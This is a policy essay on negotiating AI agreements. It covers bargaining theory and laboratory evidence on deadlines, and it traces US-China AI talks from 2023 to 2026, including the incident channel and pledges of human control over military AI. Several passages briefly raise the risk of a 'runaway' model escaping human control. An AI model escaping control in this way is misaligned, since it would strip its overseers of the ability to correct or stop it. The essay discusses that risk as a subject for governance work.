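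The five years before the Moscow talks only partly explain the quick agreement. The Americans had proposed a limited ban four years before the talks, and the text had been ready for eleven months, but there was no agreement until Khrushchev became willing to accept such a ban. Harriman thought he wanted to isolate China, which would refuse to sign. Duncan Wilson thought he was motivated partly by fear of China, but also by a wish to save money and a real desire for better relations. Because the text was well prepared, the three governments needed only 23 days to agree on it after Khrushchev publicly accepted a limited ban.

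A quick AI agreement might likewise begin with what governments can check from outside. The largest data centres are hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling, whereas research on more efficient training methods can be done in any office. Limits on the data centres alone would therefore be easier to negotiate. But the weapons laboratories moved their tests underground, which the treaty allowed, and AI companies would have a similar reason to work harder on getting dangerous capabilities from less computing power.

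## What theory and experiments say about deadlines

Nobody can rerun the Dayton talks with a later deadline, so the record of fast negotiations can't show how much a deadline contributes. Economists and psychologists have studied the question with mathematical models, in which they can vary the parties' patience and hold everything else constant, and with laboratory experiments in which students bargain against a clock.

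Time pressure can come from the harm caused by delay, which makes each month without an agreement worse than an agreement today, or from a final deadline, after which no agreement is possible. The harm from delay may fall mostly on one party, whereas a real deadline stops the talks for everyone. Wartime-pace diplomacy involves both kinds of pressure, since its supporters fear what AI companies will build during the talks and also want a fixed end date.

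### The price of being in more of a hurry

The best-known model of losses from delay is in Rubinstein (1982), *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*. Two people are dividing a pie. One proposes a split and the other accepts or refuses. After a refusal they swap roles, and this can go on forever, but the pie is worth less to both of them with every round. Each person has a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures their patience. Someone with a discount factor of 0.99 values a slice in the next round at 99% of the same slice now.

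To find the split, call the proposer's share x, and call y the share that the other person would keep if it were their turn to propose. The proposer only has to offer enough to make waiting pointless. Waiting would bring the other person y one round later, which is worth d2 × y today, where d2 is that person's discount factor. By the same reasoning the other person would offer d1 × x, where d1 is the proposer's discount factor. So x = 1 − d2y and y = 1 − d1x, and putting the second equation into the first gives

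x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1d2)

Rubinstein proved that this is the only outcome if neither person makes threats that they would not carry out.

| Proposer's discount factor (d1) | Other side's discount factor (d2) | Proposer's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 50.3% |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 9.2% |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 91.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 52.6% |

A proposer who loses 10% of a deal's value for each round of delay, against an opponent who loses 1%, gets about 9% of the total. If both lose 10%, they split it almost evenly. Haste therefore weakens a party's position only if that party is in more of a hurry than the other.

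Better staff work does not give the hasty side a larger share. If an excellent home team halved the length of every round, each side would lose about half as much per round, but the hasty proposer would still get just under 9% because the other side's rounds would be shorter too. Convincing the other government that delay is dangerous would help far more, since it would move the talks from the second row of the table to the fourth. A government that fails to convince its rival may still be right to sign, because a small share of a very valuable agreement can be better than nothing.

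The exact percentages deserve little trust. Rubinstein also analysed a version where each round of delay takes a fixed amount from each side instead of a percentage, and there even a tiny difference between those amounts determines who gets all or nearly all of the pie. If a round takes 2% of the original pie from the proposer and 3% from the other side, the proposer gets the whole pie. If the two losses are swapped, the proposer gets 2%. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave real players unequal discount factors and found that fairness and learning, as well as rational calculation, affected the results. Players tended to refuse very unequal offers.

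The model has only two parties, and each knows exactly how patient the other is. In talks on AI, neither government would know how worried the other was, and both would have reasons to hide their concern. In the model, neither party can go back on the agreement. The parties also always agree on the first offer, so the model can't explain why START I took nine years to negotiate.

Later theorists changed some of these assumptions. In Busch and Wen's *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (1995), what the parties do while they disagree affects what each gains or loses. Sufficiently patient parties may then delay agreement even though they are fully rational and know everything about each other. This version would fit AI talks better, because both countries could keep training models between sessions.

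*Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (2016) adds a deadline that arrives at an unknown moment and a chance that one's opponent is simply stubborn. Reasonable bargainers then pretend to be stubborn and hold out, at the risk of getting no deal. If truly stubborn people are very rare and stick to one fixed demand, the split no longer depends on patience and approaches the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. If stubborn people can use more complicated strategies, the result again matches that of an alternating-offers model, adapted to the deadline. Being in more of a hurry than the other side is therefore a risk, but it does not always lead to a bad deal.

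### Why a permanent agreement may take longer

Governments negotiating on AI would also have to worry about cheating. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) models cooperation between two governments in two stages. They first bargain over which of two agreements to adopt. Each prefers a different one, and both hold out until one gives in, even though having no agreement hurts them both in the meantime. They then have to keep the agreement, although either could gain by cheating until the other noticed.

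Many political scientists had argued that governments cooperate more easily if they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because the threat of future retaliation deters cheating. Fearon agrees that it deters cheating, but he argues that a long future also gives governments more reason to hold out for better terms. They would enjoy those terms for longer, and a government that cares about the distant future minds a year's delay less.

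In the version of the model with the longest delays, the average wait is

g / (r × (1 + c1 + c2 − g))

where g is the yearly difference between the two agreements, r is the rate at which both governments discount the future, and c1 and c2 are their yearly costs of having no agreement. Fearon gives an example in which g is 1, each government loses 5 a year without an agreement, and r is 10%. The average wait is one year, and there is a 63% chance of agreement within that year. If the governments care more about the future and r falls to 5%, the average wait doubles and the chance of agreement in the first year falls to about 39%. If r stays at 10% but the cost of having no agreement doubles, the wait falls to six months.

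This is compatible with Rubinstein's result that patience helps a bargainer get the larger share, because Fearon's result is about how long two patient governments will wait for that share.

Fearon extends the argument to agreements that are useful only for a limited time, such as a plan by central banks to support a currency. The shorter that time, the sooner the parties agree on average. If getting its preferred version of an AI agreement is worth one unit a year to a government, that version is worth 20 units over twenty years but only two over two years, ignoring discounting. Few governments would hold out for a year to gain two units. A temporary agreement with a review date should therefore be quicker to negotiate than a permanent treaty, because whoever loses on a clause can reopen it at the review.

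That depends on both governments expecting a real review. If they expect to renew the text unchanged, or if the temporary terms have lasting effects, they will fight over it as if it were permanent. A two-year limit on training runs that lets the weaker country catch up would still matter after it expired, and the stronger country would bargain with that in mind.

A short agreement is also harder to enforce. As its last day approaches, the threat of retaliation deters less, so each side has more reason to cheat and knows that the other does too. Fearon gives this problem little weight, partly because it can disappear when the parties are unsure which day will be the last. A published expiry date would remove that uncertainty. A review date on which the agreement continues unless the parties change it would avoid a fixed last day. But it would also favour whichever side likes the existing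 terms, which would give both sides more reason to fight over those terms at the start.

Deadlines are unlikely to help if the parties think that cheating is easy to hide. Fearon predicts that governments in that position will discuss monitoring, sign something vague, or not negotiate at all. He adds that this makes the historical record misleading, because scholars mostly study serious negotiations, which tend to happen when the parties already believe they can enforce a deal. Disputes over terms therefore look like the main obstacle. For multilateral economic sanctions, however, evidence suggests that cooperation breaks down over enforcement more than bargaining.

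Fearon's result is weakest where governments can compromise, because he allowed only two possible agreements. When many compromises are available, bargaining theory does not settle whether a longer future causes more delay. Fearon also claims only that some long-lasting agreements will produce a standoff.

### What people do as the clock runs out

*The Deadline Effect in Bargaining*, by Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker (1988), studied pairs of people who bargained anonymously by computer, with a time limit. Many reached agreement in the last few seconds. Changing the bargaining conditions affected the terms of the agreements much more than how strongly they clustered near the deadline. Lawsuits show a similar pattern. In one sample of court cases, 70% settled in the last thirty days before trial, and 13% on the day of the trial.

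An experiment at Bilkent University in Turkey in 2014 and 2015 tested how changing the time limit affects bargaining. In pairs, 360 students played the heads of two departments dividing a salary budget. They first took a 50-question general knowledge quiz. The company in the story had previously given the better performer two-thirds of the money, so a pair could plausibly see either that split or an equal one as fair. They could send offers and messages freely. Some pairs had ten minutes to agree, some had 90 seconds and a smaller group had 45 seconds. A pair that failed to agree earned nothing from the bargaining.

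| | Ten minutes | 90 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 89 | 70 |
| Pairs that failed to agree | 4.5% | 31.4% |
| Average number of proposals per pair | 11.5 | 5.2 |
| Agreements in the last tenth of the time | 41% | 73% |
| Better performer's average share, if the pair agreed | 59% | 60% |

With 45 seconds, 38% of pairs failed. The shorter limit made failure about seven times as common without changing the average split. The pairs with 90 seconds had time for several offers, so slow typing does not explain the result. They started about as far apart as the other pairs, and those who agreed had conceded about as much, but they had less time to do it. Less conclusive evidence suggests that the short limit did the most harm to pairs whose opening offers were far apart.

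People probably wait because conceding early gives up the chance that the other side will concede first. Near the deadline, that chance is almost gone. Negotiators who overestimate their own bargaining power can also delay, because each side expects the other to give in. In a model based on such optimism, the last-minute rush disappears if the deadline arrives at random and the parties can make offers often enough, since there is no last minute to wait for. In models where the parties have private information, a worse outcome after the deadline leads to more agreements, with a larger share reached at the last moment.

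*Deadline Effects in Sequential Bargaining* found that players agreed earlier when the amount to be divided shrank over time and when they took turns in the two roles. An AI negotiation would resemble the shrinking case only if both governments believed they were losing something by waiting.

In experiments Don Moore published in 2004, negotiators with a private deadline did better when they revealed it, although most expected that doing so would make them look weak. Revealing it helped because the deadline bound the other side as well. If one negotiator must stop at noon, the other can't get a deal at one o'clock either, but will hurry only if they know about the deadline.

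Moore's result is compatible with Rubinstein's finding that the side in a hurry does badly, because Moore studied final deadlines and Rubinstein studied the harm from delay. If a government says that every month of talks hurts it, it encourages the other to wait. Announcing when its team will go home puts pressure on both governments, provided the other wants a deal and believes the date. The head of government may struggle to make the date believable, because he or she could always extend it.

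### Aims, audiences and narrow thinking

Some other research differs from the Bilkent result. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne, 1998), which combined the results of earlier studies, found that high time pressure led on average to more concessions, cooperation and agreements. The effect on how people negotiated was stronger close to the deadline and in simple negotiations, and weaker against an inflexible opponent. In some more recent laboratory experiments, longer time limits led to more failed negotiations because people conceded less.

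Differences between the negotiators probably explain much of the disagreement. Carnevale and Lawler (1986), in *Time Pressure and the Development of Integrative Agreements in Bilateral Negotiations*, gave pairs of people a task in which both could gain by finding the right trade-offs. They varied the time available and whether the negotiators cared only about their own results or took a cooperative attitude. Time pressure led to failed talks and poor deals only among the self-interested negotiators, who became more competitive, held to their targets and shared less information. The cooperative negotiators lowered their targets and did well with or without time pressure.

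Carsten De Dreu's *Time Pressure and Closing of the Mind in Negotiation* (2003) reports two experiments on how people think when they are rushed. In one, they relied more on stereotypes about the kind of person they faced. In the other, they were slower to give up the mistaken belief that one side's gain had to be the other's loss, and they reached agreements that were worth less to the two sides combined. A rushed AI delegation might, for example, treat a secure site for testing monitoring equipment as a gain for one country and a loss for the other, when it could be useful to both.

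*Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation* (Mosterd and Rutte, 2000) studied a situation closer to diplomacy. It used a game with the structure of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but both do worst if neither does. Some participants bargained for themselves and others for a group to which they had to answer. Time pressure made those bargaining for themselves less competitive and more likely to agree, but it made those who answered to a group more competitive and less likely to agree.

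Diplomats always answer to somebody, so this is the most worrying laboratory result for wartime-pace diplomacy. It is also a reason to have a lead who reports to the head of government. A negotiator who needs the approval of five departments has more groups to satisfy as the deadline approaches than one with a leader's backing. Keeping the talks private may help too, as it probably did at Camp David in 1978.

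### From students to governments

The students at Bilkent earned an average of about 40 lira, enough for a week of lunches. They bargained once, with a stranger, over a single sum of money. The 31% failure rate among rushed students is therefore not a good estimate of how often rushed treaties would fail.

Some differences make the problem smaller for governments. A delegation has months, and its home team can check a proposal while the negotiators sleep, so it should be less prone to the narrow thinking De Dreu found. But leaders often make the last decisions themselves, late and tired, and a large staff can't entirely protect them from that. Other differences make the problem worse. Treaties are complicated, and Stuhlmacher and colleagues found that time pressure had a stronger effect on how people negotiated when the negotiations were simple. Governments also deal with each other again,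 so a concession under pressure today may invite more pressure next time.

In laboratory experiments, a computer ends the bargaining at the deadline, and participants who haven't agreed earn nothing. Governments can keep negotiating past a deadline, as they did at Bretton Woods and in the Iran and New START talks. A government that misses a deadline also keeps what it had before, which may suit it, as it suited Stalin in 1946.

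Laboratory results and history agree most closely on when negotiators make concessions. At both the 1958 Geneva experts' conference and Dayton, the parties settled a major dispute only near the end. The test ban fits less well, since it was quick mainly because Khrushchev changed his mind.

Diplomats can also meet a deadline by leaving issues out of the agreement, which the students could not do because they were bargaining over a single sum of money. That may be why the short limit at Bilkent produced more failures but similar terms, whereas the quick treaties succeeded with large gaps. A laboratory study of deadlines would be a better guide to diplomacy if people could drop some issues instead of having to settle everything or get nothing.

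The most relevant field research is Marco Pinfari's *Peace Negotiations and Time* (2013), which compared 68 episodes of negotiation in territorial conflicts after the Cold War to find which combinations of conditions went with success. Time pressure sometimes went with broad agreements, but durable agreements went with little or no time pressure. The harm from time pressure was greatest where there were many issues and complex decisions. This does not prove that deadlines made the agreements fragile, because mediators may be more likely to impose deadlines on talks that are already in trouble and might have produced weak agreements anyway. But the pattern fits the finding from Bilkent that a time limit is hardest on people who start far apart. An agreement covering chips, data centres, military uses and inspections would have many issues on which the parties could start far apart.

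It would be safer to set the fixed date only for a short text on one of these subjects, such as the reporting of large training runs, and negotiate the others more slowly. The parties would still leave the hardest clause until the last night, so their staffs could draft two or three versions of it and complete the technical checks before the final week.

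## How governments have negotiated on AI since 2023

The governments of the United States and China have discussed AI since November 2023, mostly as one subject among many when their presidents meet. They have never set a deadline for an agreement. Their talks show how fast ordinary diplomacy on AI moves, and how much of wartime-pace diplomacy the two governments have already adopted without calling it that.

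### From Woodside to Lima

AI was a minor item when President Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. The Carnegie Endowment judged that the best results for the White House were the return of talks between the two militaries and a Chinese promise to curb trade in fentanyl ingredients. On AI, the presidents agreed only that government experts should meet to discuss the risks of advanced systems.

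Six months later, on 14 May 2024, the experts met for one day in Geneva. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American team. According to Asia Society, the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese team. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) also lists officials from China's state planning commission, internet regulator and industry ministry, and from the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. It calls the discussion "candid and constructive" but records only an exchange of views.

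The two delegations wanted to discuss different things. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls on advanced chips. A press report, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), adds that the Chinese officials treated runaway AI as an academic concern and soon turned the discussion to chips.

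MacCarthy and Schonander also blame a mismatch between technical and political teams. Asia Society disagrees about the Americans, whom it describes as generalists from the White House and the State Department. The two accounts may differ over what counts as technical, since Chhabra and Center both worked on technology policy but neither ran a body that tests models. The governments could fix a mismatch by agreeing on whom to send, but that would not have helped much if the cause was the gap between expertise and authority that Asia Society finds in both governments.

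Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* reports that the two governments agreed to another round in later talks with Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. The second round did not take place while Biden was in office.

In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal", because it proved that the two countries could agree on something about AI. The press report that quotes him describes the commitment as a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which would go much further, because command and control includes the sensors and communications that inform a decision to launch. A military could use AI to interpret radar signals, leave the decision to a person, and still keep the Lima promise. The promise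 included no means of verification.

Sullivan advised the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but direct contact between the governments on AI safety stopped until May 2026, two years after the Geneva talks.

### Beijing, New York and Washington

After President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the White House had made no formal announcement, though Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had more or less confirmed the agreement in interviews. Bessent counted the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. A month later, Asia Society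 still found no American statement to match the Chinese one, and took this as a sign that Washington was less ready to begin.

Conditions were better than in 2024 in at least one respect. Singer points out that Chinese researchers had begun to take extreme risks more seriously. The Shanghai AI Lab, for example, had developed its own tests for these risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results resembled his company's.

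Responsibility on the American side had also moved from diplomats to the Treasury. The AI dialogue grew out of the trade negotiations, which Bessent was already leading. Asia Society expected his small staff to struggle to coordinate all the departments that would want a place in the talks.

Four months passed before the next known round. In early September it was not even certain that AI would be on the agenda. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) mentions a report that denied it, and proposes five results that the talks should aim for:

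- an emergency line for urgent AI safety problems
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI
- a working group on slowing AI development, with a date for its next meeting
- a joint declaration that both countries should publish research on keeping AI under control
- a statement by the two presidents on the risk of losing control of AI

Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng for trade talks in New York on Sunday 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, mentions AI in its headline but only in the last sentence of its text. The Americans proposed that each government alert the other to AI incidents that threaten national security. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, the Americans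 kept chip controls out of the discussion, and by the next day Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal.

Xi arrived in Washington that Wednesday for a three-day state visit. Late on Friday, five days after the proposal, the White House announced that the two countries would set up an *incident channel*, a standing line that governments use to warn each other of serious accidents or unexplained events. They would also hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

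This was the fastest step in the record, and the approaching summit probably helped, since a state visit is expected to produce results. Like the quick treaties of the past, it also left a lot out. Berkowitz (2026) observes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody explained which incidents would be serious enough to report or what one government would have to tell the other. Of the Center for American Progress's five results, the summit produced an outline of the emergency line and a date for another exchange of views.

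### Two texts of one agreement

The United States and China each published their own account of the September agreement. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the American fact sheet and the Chinese State Council's text.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
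| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) also presents "super intelligence" as a term both leaders had agreed to use. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. Global Times' *Chinese FM comments on US' use of 'superintelligence' instead of 'artificial intelligence'* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. The ministry continued to say "artificial intelligence".

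The ambiguity of "SI" is harmless for now, because American officials use the term for all AI. It would cause problems in a treaty, because researchers use the term more strictly, and no government has admitted to having superintelligence in their sense. A clause about SI incidents could therefore be read to cover every chatbot or nothing at all. A drafting team would have to define the term before anything else.

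Both texts speak of the "next" exchange, which suggests that the two governments counted the New York conversation as the first.

### What Shenzhen produced

Bessent set out his aims for the following round on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue. He also expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He warned against illusions about their differences.

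Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, including those in data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the meeting lasted an hour. The same newspaper's *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes an afternoon of talks at a state guesthouse, followed by an unplanned lunch that kept President Putin waiting. On either account, the two leaders had to cover trade, Iran, drugs and Taiwan in that time as well as AI.

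The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had reached an agreement on military AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that a person should take part in every military decision made by SI, and that the technology should not act on its own in "major military actions". The second condition is much narrower than the first, and he did not say what makes an action major.

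The Chinese account mentions no such agreement. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and always keep it under human control. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide over life and death"), on the Czech site Centrum.cz, points out that the foreign ministry's text mentions no limits on military systems. It also asks whether a commander could satisfy the American version by approving a whole operation, or would have to confirm each strike.

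VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* confirms that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that a week after Bessent's interview, neither government had explained how it would work. The Shenzhen agreement may be wider than the Lima one, since it would cover conventional weapons too, but it is vaguer and rests on one minister's word. The two leaders may have agreed on a general principle that Bessent then described in his own terms, or Beijing may have accepted the military part and preferred not to publish it.

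Trump went further than Bessent by saying that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" and wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd (2026) in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. In September, Trump had been reluctant to add any guardrails. This change of tone may matter more than his exact words, but no text has followed.

It is unclear whether the Dialogue met in November, as both governments had promised. Press accounts of Shenzhen describe a conversation between the presidents, not a working session of officials. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements included nothing about who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

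Trump and Xi expected to meet for the fourth time that year at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December. In Shenzhen they had promised to develop an action plan for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" and to cooperate more on AI. But the most urgent business before Miami was the dispute over chips and a trade truce due to end on 10 January 2027.

### The pace so far

| Round | Who led | Time spent | Gap to the next round | Result on AI |
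|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | The presidents | Part of a one-day summit | 6 months | A promise that experts would meet |
| Geneva, May 2024 | National Security Council and State Department; Chinese foreign ministry | 1 day | 6 months | An exchange of views |
| Lima, November 2024 | The presidents | Part of one meeting | 18 months | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons |
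| Beijing, May 2026 | The presidents | Part of a three-day visit | 4 months | A dialogue, which only China announced formally |
| New York, September 2026 | US Treasury; a Chinese vice-premier | Part of a day of trade talks | 3 days | An American proposal for incident alerts |
| Washington, September 2026 | The presidents | Part of a three-day visit | 8 weeks | Separate texts on a dialogue and an incident channel |
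| Shenzhen, November 2026 | The presidents | Part of a meeting of an hour or more | Under a month, if they meet in Miami | A Chinese text on human control; a spoken American claim about military AI |

The period from Woodside to Shenzhen lasted 1,100 days, about a month longer than the Manhattan Project took to reach the Trinity test. In that time, American and Chinese officials appear to have held formal talks about AI alone on one publicly reported day, in Geneva, unless the Dialogue met separately in November. By comparison, the Board of Consultants spent 52 days on its plan in 1946.

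The rounds have become more frequent, though. The presidents let 18 months pass between Lima and Beijing, but only eight weeks between Washington and Shenzhen. Frequent summits give officials a series of small deadlines, and New York suggests that these can work. But a summit is a deadline for announcing something, and the easiest thing to announce is another meeting. The only date in the September texts is for the next exchange of views, which the governments can hold without agreeing on anything. Wartime-pace diplomacy requires a fixed end date, which would have to be a deadline for agreeing on a text.

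The two governments have come closest to having a lead negotiator with the leader's authority. Bessent is a cabinet member whom Trump chose for the job, and He Lifeng is a vice-premier, so they rank well above the officials who met in Geneva. Bessent's power over other American departments is less certain. He had spoken publicly of differences with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions, but played them down after Shenzhen, saying that everyone was committed to following the President's instructions. The Treasury helped draft the November chip rules, so it is hard to tell whether he lost an argument or agreed with the result.

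Those rules are the best evidence of whether the AI talks had first call on government resources. The administration issued them three days before the presidents met, when the quarrel was likely to take up time in the meeting. It may have had good reasons for the rules, but issuing them then does not suggest that it put the AI talks ahead of other business.

There is also no sign that either side has full-time staff for the AI talks. Bessent runs the Treasury and the trade negotiations, and He Lifeng manages the same trade talks for China. Trade and military issues do have standing bodies. A Board of Trade that grew out of the May summit held its first meeting, by video, on 13 November and planned a working group on agriculture. The two militaries have standing groups that met for two days in Washington and three in Shanghai that month, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation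 of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Even so, the militaries were still trying to finish a memorandum on preventing accidents, delayed in part by differing views inside the American administration. Regular staff can prepare a text, but more senior officials have to decide what their own government wants.

### Why both governments are cautious

The United States fears losing its lead. "We can't pause," Bessent said on 8 September, because the Chinese would not. The Center for American Progress notes that, on an optimistic reading, this leaves an opening, since Chinese cooperation would remove his reason. But after Shenzhen he also told CNBC that American companies had to stay ahead because their models were the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese ones that attackers were using. On that view, the lead is itself a safety measure, and giving it up for an agreement would be a loss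 even if China kept its word.

Trump also made an economic argument, saying he would accept reasonable rules but not ones that destroy trillions of dollars of value. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Sullivan, who dealt with Chinese officials for four years, said that they naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap. The United States asks China to hold back for the sake of safety while restricting China's supply of chips for the sake of competition, and from Beijing the two policies can look like one. In a post that many observers read as China's conditions for the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV asked the United States to separate real security threats from mere technological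 competition. It also asked the United States to prove that any rules would bind American companies, starting with an investigation of Anthropic.

The Center for American Progress replies that the United States has already met much of the second condition. In 2026 the United States delayed or restricted the release of several American models, while its review process exempted Chinese models that anyone can download. Beijing would find this reply more convincing if the review process were public. The Center also suggests that the Chinese Communist Party has a selfish reason to talk, because a runaway model from a hurried American company could cause chaos in China and threaten the party's rule. This is a guess about Chinese thinking, but it is consistent with Xi's repeated calls for human control.

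These fears conflict once the two sides discuss a specific limit. Freezing both countries' models at today's level would preserve the American lead, so China would have more reason to refuse. A common ceiling somewhat above today's best models would let China catch up while American companies waited, which would give the United States more reason to refuse. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He thought the September results might already be near the most the relationship would allow.

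Leaving chips out of the talks has helped the United States and China to talk at all. Singer thinks the United States should keep refusing to trade chips for safety promises, and the narrow treaties of the past support limiting the scope of the talks. But China most obviously wants looser chip controls. Without offering them, the United States has to persuade China that an agreement is worth having for its own sake. That is plausible for incident alerts, which require little and protect both countries, but much less so for limits on training.

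Neither the US nor the Chinese government has acted as though delay were hurting it. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that, before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. In Rubinstein's model, this means neither side is penalised for being the one in a hurry. But it also means that the two leaders who would have to order a wartime pace are not yet persuaded by the main argument for it.

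### The United Nations track

China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. Guo Jiakun repeated this position in September while praising the new dialogue with Washington, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The United States rejects anything that looks like global control, so the two countries disagree about the forum as well as the rules.

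The United Nations has moved slowly. In September 2024 its members promised, in the Global Digital Compact, to create an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. The General Assembly adopted the terms for both in August 2025. It gave the panel forty members, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence once a year without prescribing policy. It scheduled the dialogue's first meeting for July 2026 in Geneva, 22 months after the promise, and the second for 2027 in New York.

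Washington and Beijing took four months to go from the Beijing summit to their conversation in New York, but they were only two governments and had less to organise. The United Nations bodies also have a different job, since they can't set binding limits on AI and weren't asked to write a treaty. The panel could still save negotiators some time if its reports provided a description of the risks that neither the American nor the Chinese delegation had written.

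## The staff an intensive AI negotiation would need

At the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, President Trump had his secretaries of state, the treasury and commerce at the table, along with his trade representative. Xi Jinping brought Foreign Minister Wang Yi, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Cai Qi, his chief of staff. Argumenty i Fakty (2026), a Russian newspaper, took the names from the broadcast of the meeting. None of these officials tests frontier models, though the Commerce Department houses the American centre that does.

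The meeting is a small example of Asia Society's expertise-authority gap, in which power and the ability to test models lie with different people. A government needs five things for talks on frontier AI: technical testing, national-security review, a view of the effects on industry, diplomacy, and permission from top leaders. No US agency combines all five, and China has a similar problem. A delegation working at wartime pace would have to bring them together in one team.

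### Who holds what in Washington

The table is based mainly on Asia Society's map of the American agencies.

| Body | What it could bring to talks | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, in the Commerce Department | The government's largest group of frontier-model testers, and testing agreements with five leading companies | Power over a model's release |
| Energy Department and its nuclear laboratories | Classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks, since April 2024 | Responsibility for most other AI risks |
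| National Security Agency (NSA) | Secret knowledge of cyber-attack and defence, and great influence inside the government | An obvious place in early talks with a rival, because it is an intelligence agency |
| National Cyber Director and the cybersecurity agency CISA | Coordination of cyber defence | A remit beyond cybersecurity |
| State Department | Diplomats and arms controllers | The lead role, which went to the Treasury |
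| Treasury | Scott Bessent's access to the President and his lead in the trade talks | A large staff, or much history in AI |
| White House science office | Closeness to the President and ties with industry | A record of work on governing frontier models |

Talks on model limits would need CAISI more than any other body, but it lost two heads between April and July. In April the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The director of its parent institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), took over as acting head. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its test results, and Senator Ted Budd raised those reports with two White House officials in his *CAISI Letter*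 (2026). By October the administration had also renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British equivalent's budget. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, arrives at about $15 million by adding part of a loan. It estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people if CAISI spent nothing on computing or contractors. The administration asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, which IFP considers barely enough for a minimal version of the centre. IFP thinks CAISI would need $84 million to do everything the administration's AI plan assigns to it.

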